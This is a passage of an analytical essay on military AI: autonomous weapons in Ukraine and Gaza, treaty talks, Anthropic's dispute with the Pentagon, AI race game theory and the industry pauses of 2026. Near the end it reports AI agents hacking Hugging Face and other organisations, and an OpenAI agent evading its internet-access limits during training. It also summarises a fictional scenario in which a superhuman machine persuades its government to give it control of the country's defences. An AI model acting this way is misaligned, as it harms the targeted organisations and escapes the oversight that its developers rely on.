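That claim was too sweeping even then. Automatic guns like C-RAM already fired unless somebody stopped them, and since the 1990s Israel had been selling Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. It is harder to say how many autonomous weapons armies use now. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya without an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

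The swarms came later than predicted and were never as small as the nearly dust-sized devices Kurzweil had in mind. In October 2016, three American fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a group. Each was about 16 centimetres long and carried no weapon.

The order "Take that hill" roughly fits the third of three levels of control that Cooke describes. At the first, a person approves each shot. At the second, a person decides when and where to open fire, and the weapon picks the individual targets. At the third, a person sets the boundaries and rules of a mission, and the weapon does the rest. Cooke expected new weapons to stay semi-autonomous for perhaps another 30 to 50 years. Ukraine may be moving faster. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software that lets a few drones, usually three, coordinate with one another on when each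 should drop its bombs. A soldier still chose the target.

The US military still had about 1.3 million people on active duty in 2025. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had cancelled its most ambitious plan, the Future Combat System, in 2009, after the Army had spent about $18 billion on it. He objected mainly to the system's vehicles, which had light armour because their designers believed better information would keep crews out of danger, but roadside bombs in Iraq had shown how often crews could be surprised.

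Kurzweil was most clearly wrong about wars between states. He told Ball that future struggles "will tend not to be classical struggles between nation states". But the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to *UCDP* (2026), a summary of Uppsala University's conflict data. The 2025 conflicts included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia.

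He was right in one respect, because only eight of the 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025 had states on both sides. But one of those eight, Russia's war against Ukraine, caused about 62 per cent of the world's battle deaths. He reasoned that electronic networks would spread democracy and that democracies rarely fight one another. It may still be true that democracies rarely fight one another, since Russia is not a democracy. But the networks did not spread democracy as he expected, and governments like Russia's learned to control them.

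### Whose deaths Kurzweil counted

Kurzweil's rough figures imply that a hundred times as many Americans died in Vietnam as in recent wars. The actual tolls were about 58,000 in Vietnam and 4,500 in Iraq, a ratio of only about 13 to 1.

The more serious problem is the omission of Vietnamese and Iraqi deaths. In 1995 Vietnam's government estimated that the war had killed 1.1 million fighters on the communist side and as many as 2 million civilians. On those figures, American troops made up about 2 per cent of the dead. The Iraq war killed fewer people, but again far more Iraqis than Americans. Iraq Body Count, a project that collects reports of violent deaths, had recorded more than 110,000 civilian deaths by the time American forces left in 2011. It counts only reported deaths, and surveys of Iraqi households produced much higher totals.

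Civilian deaths fell between the two wars, roughly in line with American ones. Precise weapons explain little of this decline, though Kurzweil could cite it as support. Iraq Body Count attributed only about 13 per cent of the civilian deaths directly to the American-led coalition. Insurgents, militias, criminals and unidentified attackers killed the rest. Perfect American aim would therefore have saved about one victim in eight. The invasion set off most of the violence, and more precise bombs could not have prevented it.

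Counting only American deaths also makes a remote war look harmless. Singer reports that by 2010 the United States had carried out more than 130 drone strikes in Pakistan without risking a pilot. The strikes had killed as many as 40 leaders of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups. Estimates of civilian deaths ranged from 200 to 1,000, or 5 to 25 for each leader. Congress did not debate the campaign, although it involved more than three times as many strikes as manned bombers made in the opening round of the Kosovo war. Singer thought remote weapons might make wars easier to start, because voters are less likely to object when none of their own soldiers die.

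The worldwide figures give no sign of a less deadly age. Uppsala University counts about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025:

- about 153,600 in conflicts that involved a state, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine
- about 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians
- about 14,500 in fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels

PRIO puts the total for 2024 at 188,000. Attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold, which accounts for most of the increase and perhaps all of it. The largest massacres followed the fall of El Fasher, a city in Sudan, to a paramilitary force. People who intend to kill civilians do not need more precise weapons, so these deaths are little evidence for or against military AI. They do show that Kurzweil's remedy addressed only a small part of the problem.

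### Precise drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a more direct test. Both armies use small "first-person-view" drones, which send live video to an operator up to about 30 kilometres away. Each drone carries a small explosive, such as a grenade or mortar shell, and either drops it or dives into the target. The drones are accurate enough to fly through the windscreen of a fast-moving car. Ukraine bought thousands in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024.

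The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025) found that the better targeting of short-range drones had not protected civilians. By the end of April 2025, these drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635. In some months they caused more civilian casualties than missiles, artillery or bombs dropped from aircraft. Operators attacked ambulances and people handing out aid. In Kherson they followed buses along their regular routes and dropped munitions through the roof vents.

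In October 2024 a drone followed a 68-year-old man who was driving home from buying vegetables with his wife. He stopped and got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age, and put his hands up. The operator, who presumably had a good view of him through the camera, then dropped a shell on him, but he survived.

Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory caused about 89 per cent of the casualties. The monitors watched more than 100 Russian videos of attacks, but they could not examine Ukrainian operators in the same way because Ukraine had not published footage of its strikes in occupied areas or in Russia.

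Good cameras may have made drones more dangerous for civilian men. Men made up about two-thirds of the drones' civilian victims, but only 50 to 55 per cent of the victims of other weapons in the Kherson region. An artillery shell kills whoever is near it, but a drone operator can see that somebody is a man, and the monitors suspect that operators often assumed he was a soldier. A program trained on those operators' choices would probably learn the same assumption, much as the network in Yudkowsky's story learned to detect the weather.

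Since then the danger has grown. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that short-range drones killed at least 111 civilians and injured 710 in July 2026, the worst month on record for these weapons. The UN mission's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) counts 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured by all weapons in October 2026, almost twice as many as in October 2025. A Bulgarian summary of the same figures, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026), breaks down most of these casualties by weapon, and the last row of the table gives the rest.

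| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 |

Some evidence supports Kurzweil. About 15 per cent of the people hit by short-range drones died, compared with 22 per cent of those hit by glide bombs, which are much larger. But one month of data is weak evidence, and a weapon that kills a smaller share of the people it hits can still kill more people in total if an army has millions of them. No one knows how many civilians would have died if both armies had relied on artillery instead.

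The war in Ukraine also tests the idea that the weakness of radio links would push armies towards autonomy. Both sides jam the signals between drones and their operators. Some manufacturers responded with software that locks on to a target the operator has picked and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Others connected the drone to its operator with a long, thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam. The fibre leaves all the decisions to the operator, so jamming makes autonomy more attractive but not necessary.

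### A list of targets in Gaza

In Gaza the dispute is about software that helps people choose whom to attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10 per cent of these identifications were wrong. They also said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

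If the officers were right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the whole list at that speed would take

37,000 × 20 = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

or 26 eight-hour shifts for one officer. Kurzweil had thought that large numbers of weapons would make human control impractical. Here a large number of targets had a similar effect, although a person approved each one.

Israel's army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to check each target independently. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the system is secret and the officers were anonymous. The most damaging part of Abraham's account concerns human decisions. According to the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed in the first weeks of the war, and often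 used unguided bombs on these militants to save expensive precision bombs.

Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May of that year. That was about 17 per cent of the 53,000 deaths the ministry had counted by then. Israel disputed the figures. The true share of fighters is probably higher, since the army would not have known every fighter's name, but even if it were twice as high, about two-thirds of the dead would be civilians.

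None of this shows that AI caused the deaths, because an army can bomb a crowded city heavily without it. But if Abraham's sources are right, the software removed a limit on bombing. Before the war, officers took so long to identify each target that they ran out of targets. A system that produces thousands of names lets an army keep bombing for as long as it has bombs.

### Could a machine obey the laws of war?

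Philosophers and roboticists, mostly outside the singularity movement, began to argue about autonomous weapons shortly before 2010. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought the machines were dangerous because they were too stupid. He and the others in the debate were not worried about superintelligence.

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain. Sharkey argued that no robot could do either. Its sensors might detect a person, but nobody could write a definition of "civilian" that a computer could apply, since whether someone is a civilian often depends on what they are doing and why. He thought machines were even less able to weigh a military advantage against children's lives. Singer similarly argued that a robot may spot a man's rifle from a kilometre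 away and detect that he has just fired it, but will struggle to tell whether he is an insurgent, an ally or a shopkeeper.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made a different objection in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that war can be just only if somebody can fairly be blamed for wrongful killing. If an autonomous weapon killed soldiers who were trying to surrender, he thought nobody could be. The programmers might have warned that it could make mistakes, and they could not have predicted each choice it would make. The officer who sent it did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

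An accident that same year raised a simpler version of the problem. Singer describes an automatic anti-aircraft gun in South Africa that was supposed to fire into the sky during an exercise. Instead, it levelled its barrel and fired in a circle, killing nine soldiers before it ran out of ammunition. Investigators blamed a "software glitch". Courts can usually deal with a faulty gun by asking whether the manufacturer or the army was negligent. Sparrow's case is harder because the weapon works as its designers intended and still makes a terrible choice.

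Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took the other side in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which grew out of research for the US Army. He started with soldiers' bad behaviour, citing an Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Soldiers get angry and frightened, and they want revenge when their friends die. Arkin argued that a robot would have none of these feelings and would not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could wait until it was sure.

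Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for such robots. Before the robot fires, this program checks the planned attack against rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them. Arkin wanted robots to do better than soldiers, though he did not claim they would be perfect. He later supported a moratorium on their use until they could outperform soldiers.

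Cooke extended this argument in 2019. He wrote that people make mistakes at about the same rate as ever while machines improve quickly, so machines will eventually make fewer mistakes about whom to kill. He asked whether it would then be right to accept avoidable deaths just to have a person to blame. This is a good challenge to Sparrow, who has to say yes. Sparrow's best reply is that responsibility also saves lives, because officers who might go to prison take more care.

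Cooke's comparison is hard to make. Engineers can measure how often a machine recognises a tank because they know which pictures contain tanks. After an air strike, often nobody knows which of the dead were fighters unless someone investigates, and armies investigate few strikes. A machine trained on an army's own records would repeat the army's mistakes, and a test based on those records would score the mistakes as correct.

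The war in Ukraine suggests a more basic limit to Arkin's plan. If his robot worked, it would never have dropped a shell on an old man with his hands up. But some Russian operators' videos of attacks on civilians ended up on pro-Russian social media channels, and an army that tolerates such attacks is unlikely to install a program that forbids them. The governor would help most in armies that already want to obey the law. Those armies also make deadly mistakes, so Arkin's idea could still save lives. In 2015, for example, an American aircraft destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

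### From an open letter to two more years of talks

In 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their cause became much better known in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. The signatories accepted Kurzweil's point that robots could reduce casualties for the army that owned them, but agreed with Singer that they would also make it easier to go to war. They warned that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy.

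The United States had already chosen a looser rule. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive does not ban such weapons or say what level is appropriate. Cooke observed that an earlier phrase about choosing "specified target groups" left unclear whether everybody inside a marked area could count as a group.

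Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention's latest review conference ended on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that experts instead got two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding.

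According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. A treaty negotiated there could pass without the main military powers, but it would not bind them.

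The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict all others. Such a treaty would ban a drone that searches a town for men with rifles but could allow an automatic gun that shoots down rockets. The proposal partly answers Cooke's objection that a ban would stop responsible governments from developing machines that could spare civilians, because they could still work on machines that withhold fire.

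Cooke also argued that a ban would fail because the technology was already available. That is a reason to expect some cheating, but most armies have given up chemical weapons, which are also fairly easy to make. The convention's members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. They gave up little by doing so, but giving up drones would be a bigger sacrifice because drones now decide battles.

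### Companies and their biggest customer

While the talks continued, AI companies set limits of their own, and some later removed them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the open letter ten years earlier and by then headed Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

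Anthropic, by contrast, kept its restrictions on military use of its model, Claude. Claude was already running on classified American military systems, and it reportedly played a part in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then asked Anthropic to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused in February, and in March the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, which shut it out of defence contracts.

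Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and feared that it would kill the wrong people. A better model would remove this objection, which makes it close to Sharkey's and quite different from Sparrow's. The Pentagon also worried about AI failing in battle. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

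In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another version by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The courts applied different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The Washington judges thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. They held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract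 term, and they saw no link to the company's public campaigning.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

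Kurzweil had trusted customers to reject AI that behaved badly. The Pentagon, a very powerful customer, instead rejected a product because of the limits its maker had placed on it. It still got what it asked for, because other companies were willing to sell it AI on its terms. If a country wants limits on military AI to last, it will need to write them into law so that they do not depend on one supplier's willingness to insist on them.

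### Nuclear weapons and the soldiers' singularity

Later writers paid much more attention to AI in the control of nuclear weapons than the movement had. Few expect a government to let a computer launch missiles. They worry more that AI will give false warnings or bad advice to leaders who have only minutes to decide. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer might find it harder to disagree with a much better system after years of seeing it be right.

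In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. The models may have detected that they were playing roles, so this is weak evidence of what they would advise in a real crisis, but it is still a good reason not to ask them for advice in one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is a statement with no provision for inspections, and it does not cover the advice those people receive from AI.

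Some military writers now use the movement's ideas. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), published by the US Marine Corps University's press, applies Bostrom's singleton to war. A machine that made all of a society's highest decisions would also control its nuclear strategy. It might end war altogether, or start one between the countries that had such a machine and those still trying to build one. Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist, thought in 2023 that such machines were "decades if not centuries away".

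By February 2026, Zweibelson expected AI to surpass human ability within ten years. His *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from Kurzweil's term and quotes Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil. It opens with a story in which America and China both build superhuman machines and forbid them to harm any human. In May 2030 the American machine persuades its government to give it control of all the country's defences. The Chinese machine attacks within twelve hours, and the two destroy each other and almost all advanced technology. Both obey the rule against harming people directly, but everyone is left living as people did in the seventeenth century.

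Good had imagined American and Russian machines deciding to join together. Zweibelson's two machines fight because each sees the other as a threat, a more plausible outcome if they share their governments' aims. His story also repeats an old objection to Asimov's laws, that a machine can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose.

Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race for such a machine and to avoid the disaster that might follow. These aims may conflict. He quotes Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares as saying that everyone will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. If they are right, using such methods would lead to disaster whether the Americans or the Chinese finished first.

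## Can AI be slowed when rivals gain by going ahead?

Vinge thought a ban on advanced AI would only let somebody else build it first, and Kurzweil later used much the same argument against Joy. But America and China would both do better not to build a machine that would kill everyone. Whether Vinge and Kurzweil were right therefore depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks the race is, and on whether it can tell what the other side is doing.

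### A race between two countries

A simple game with invented numbers shows the conditions Vinge's argument depends on. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A country that races alone gets 10 points, because it gains a decisive lead. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each gets 3. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0.

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10 instead of 6, and if the rival races, racing is worth 3 instead of 0. So both countries race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this version Vinge is right, and a treaty would not help unless somebody enforced it.

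But these numbers leave out the danger. Let *p* be the chance that any race, with one country in it or two, ends in a catastrophe worth −20 to both. The outcomes are then worth:

- both hold back: 6
- race alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*
- both race: 3(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 3 − 23*p*
- hold back while the other races: −20*p*

A country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same if 6 is more than 10 − 30*p*, which is true when *p* is above 4 ÷ 30, or about 0.13. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because 3 − 23*p* is more than −20*p* whenever *p* is below 1. The catastrophe would hit it anyway, and racing gives it a share of any gains. When *p* is above about 0.13, joint restraint and a shared race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on whether the countries trust each other to hold back.

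| Chance of catastrophe in a race | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | no level of trust is enough |
| 15% | 84% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 12% |

In this game, the more frightened the countries are, the less they need to trust each other, although Vinge thought fear would make no difference. But both have to be frightened. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 50, the first will race, and the second will expect this and race too. Nobody knows how to measure *p*, so an honest disagreement about it could start a race.

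In the game, each country makes one irreversible choice. Real governments can slow down a little, watch what their rivals do and respond, which makes cooperation easier. The game also leaves out the companies that do most of the AI development. In it, a lone racer runs the same risk as two rivals, although a country with a comfortable lead could be more careful. That would make racing alone safer, and so more tempting.

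### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

Some believers in the singularity had supported this argument by pointing to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) asked how far the nuclear comparison holds for software as intelligent as a person. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in an extended abstract.

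They did not expect a race over drones to matter much, since a country that fell slightly behind could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They were worried about a country that started an intelligence explosion a few months before anyone else. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a lead of six months would be worth

0.5 × 100 = 50 years

of ordinary progress, and the leader might be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. (Research is not the only limit, since somebody still has to build the weapons.) Leads of this length are realistic. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it.

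Such a lead would be a strong reason to race, but Shulman and Armstrong thought it was also a reason to agree to control AI. Deterrence is stable enough that countries can live with one more nuclear power. An intelligence explosion anywhere would threaten all of them, through an accident or the winner's power over everyone else. States therefore had more to gain from controlling AI than nuclear weapons.

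The history of nuclear weapons offers no good precedent for the risk of an AI accident. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was extremely improbable. Nobody knows whether their leaders would have given up the bomb if the chance had been 5 per cent. With AI, the whole world would share the risk while the winner kept most of the benefit, and Shulman and Armstrong expected the competitors least worried about the risk to take the lead.

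They also thought an AI agreement would be much harder to keep. Ordinary AI is useful, so few voters would want to restrict it because of a distant danger. A nuclear bomb needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, but they thought AI needed only skilled people and computers. Checking for it would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and machines in every country that signed. Sanctions can punish a state that secretly builds a bomb, but one that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

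Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone else and "go slow" from then on. This would slow AI only after somebody had won the first part of the race, and the rest of the world would have to trust the winner. Shulman and Armstrong listed permanent totalitarianism among the possible results of a national monopoly.

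They assumed that governments would want to control the research. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* similarly predicts that the US military will at some point confiscate the project "from Google or Goldman Sachs". By 2026 this had not happened, and private companies were still ahead. A reader who commented on the 2011 abstract had reasonably asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too. He wondered if IBM might destroy humanity, though IBM was not among the companies that came to lead.

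### What inspectors would have to check

Shulman and Armstrong were too pessimistic about monitoring the equipment used to develop AI. Developers of the leading AI systems now need thousands of specialised chips in enormous data centres, which inspectors could count, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses this. Countries that joined would track their AI chips and move them into a smaller number of declared data centres. They would monitor any training run that used more than 10²² calculations and forbid any that used more than 10²⁴. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies bought in 2023, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training. A thousand of them would reach the upper limit in

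10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

This limit is strict, since GPT-4 probably took about twenty times as much computing in 2022. It is also hard to police, because a thousand chips would fit in one large room and companies have bought millions. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips sold before the agreement began. Researchers also keep finding ways to train better systems with less computing, so MIRI would restrict some research as well as chips. This raises Joy's problem of policing knowledge again.

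*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that inspections to check whether a country is complying with an agreement can also reveal its weaknesses, so a government may turn down an agreement it would otherwise want. For example, an inspector who checks what AI system a data centre is training may also learn how to train it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that whether countries sign an agreement can depend on how well they can check on each other. But an analysis in War on the Rocks argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. In the two-country game, for example, both sides would still prefer to race at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if good inspections made each almost certain that the other was holding back.

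### When teams cut corners

That game treats the danger as fixed, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competitors choose it. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so being more careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

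A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. All the teams then choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

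- its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*
- it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now less safe, which costs it *ε*/*n*

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, they take every precaution. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

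| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, and usually more dangerous when more teams compete. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

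Surprisingly, ignorance about capability is safest in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a good reason to skip precautions. This seems bad for treaties, which need openness, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy hinders trust. However, their model only considers information about capability. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was still doing its safety work, without revealing how close it was to finishing, would give the other teams less reason to rush.

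The figures for full enmity are too gloomy, because they assume that an American official, for example, would think a Chinese AI that worked properly was as bad as a global disaster. At an enmity of 0.2, two teams that have full information still face a 19 per cent chance of disaster, which is terrible. Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the model that teams should merge, share discoveries, and favour kinds of research in which carelessness saves little time. This advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

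### Two limits on nuclear weapons

Vinge's argument does not apply to every military technology. Nuclear tests help designers to improve their weapons, but Russia has not held one since the Soviet Union's last in 1990, the United States since 1992 or China since 1996. By June 2009, 180 countries had signed a treaty banning the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty never came into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Even so, North Korea was the only country to test a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

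This counts against Vinge's argument, since rivals gave up a real advantage without a binding law. But the advantage was small, because they had already carried out about two thousand tests and could simulate new ones on computers. They could also detect cheating from a distance, because seismometers in other countries pick up large underground explosions, but seismometers can't detect an AI training run.

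The second case is START, which limited American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Since the Cold War* (2009), a speaker says its very elaborate system of on-site inspections worked. It worked partly because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. The earlier INF treaty on shorter-range missiles survived suspected cheating. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States judged in September 1991 that the Soviet Union had probably violated it, but by then the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Even a little cheating might defeat an AI agreement if a single hidden project could win the race.

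These agreements also end. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of how inspectors monitored nuclear arms treaties, reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion about AI. Checking on AI development could be about as difficult as checking on nuclear weapons was, provided that it still requires thousands of specialised chips and governments prepare the methods beforehand. Governments may not want to prepare until something frightens them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* observes that nuclear arms control gained support only as people recognised the scale of the threat.

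### From an open letter to threats of sabotage

The first big attempt to slow AI by general agreement failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, and no government made one stop. Musk had set up a new AI company in the same month the letter was published. In December, Google announced a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests.

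A request with no inspections or penalties is a poor test of whether a ban would work. There is stronger evidence for Vinge's prediction that AI progress would continue alongside fear of it. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and then kept building AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It argued that a country making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with strikes on data centres. It called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

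Sabotage would change the two-country game. If it stopped a lone racer half the time and left it with nothing, racing alone would be worth

0.5 × 10 = 5

which is less than the 6 from joint restraint. Each country would then hold back if the other did, even with no fear of catastrophe. But the calculation leaves out the war that a strike on a data centre might start. The threat also works only if rivals can see how close a project is to success. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI exists. In that period a country might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to win.

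A few months after the paper appeared, Wang joined Meta to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning behind the new policy is very close to Vinge's.

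Companies did pause after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

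These pauses are evidence that competition does not always stop a company from slowing down, because OpenAI held back a product while its rivals were close behind. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each company was responding to its own failures, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits and investigations as well as existential risk. Most of the pauses were also short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Its competitors did not wait for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30.

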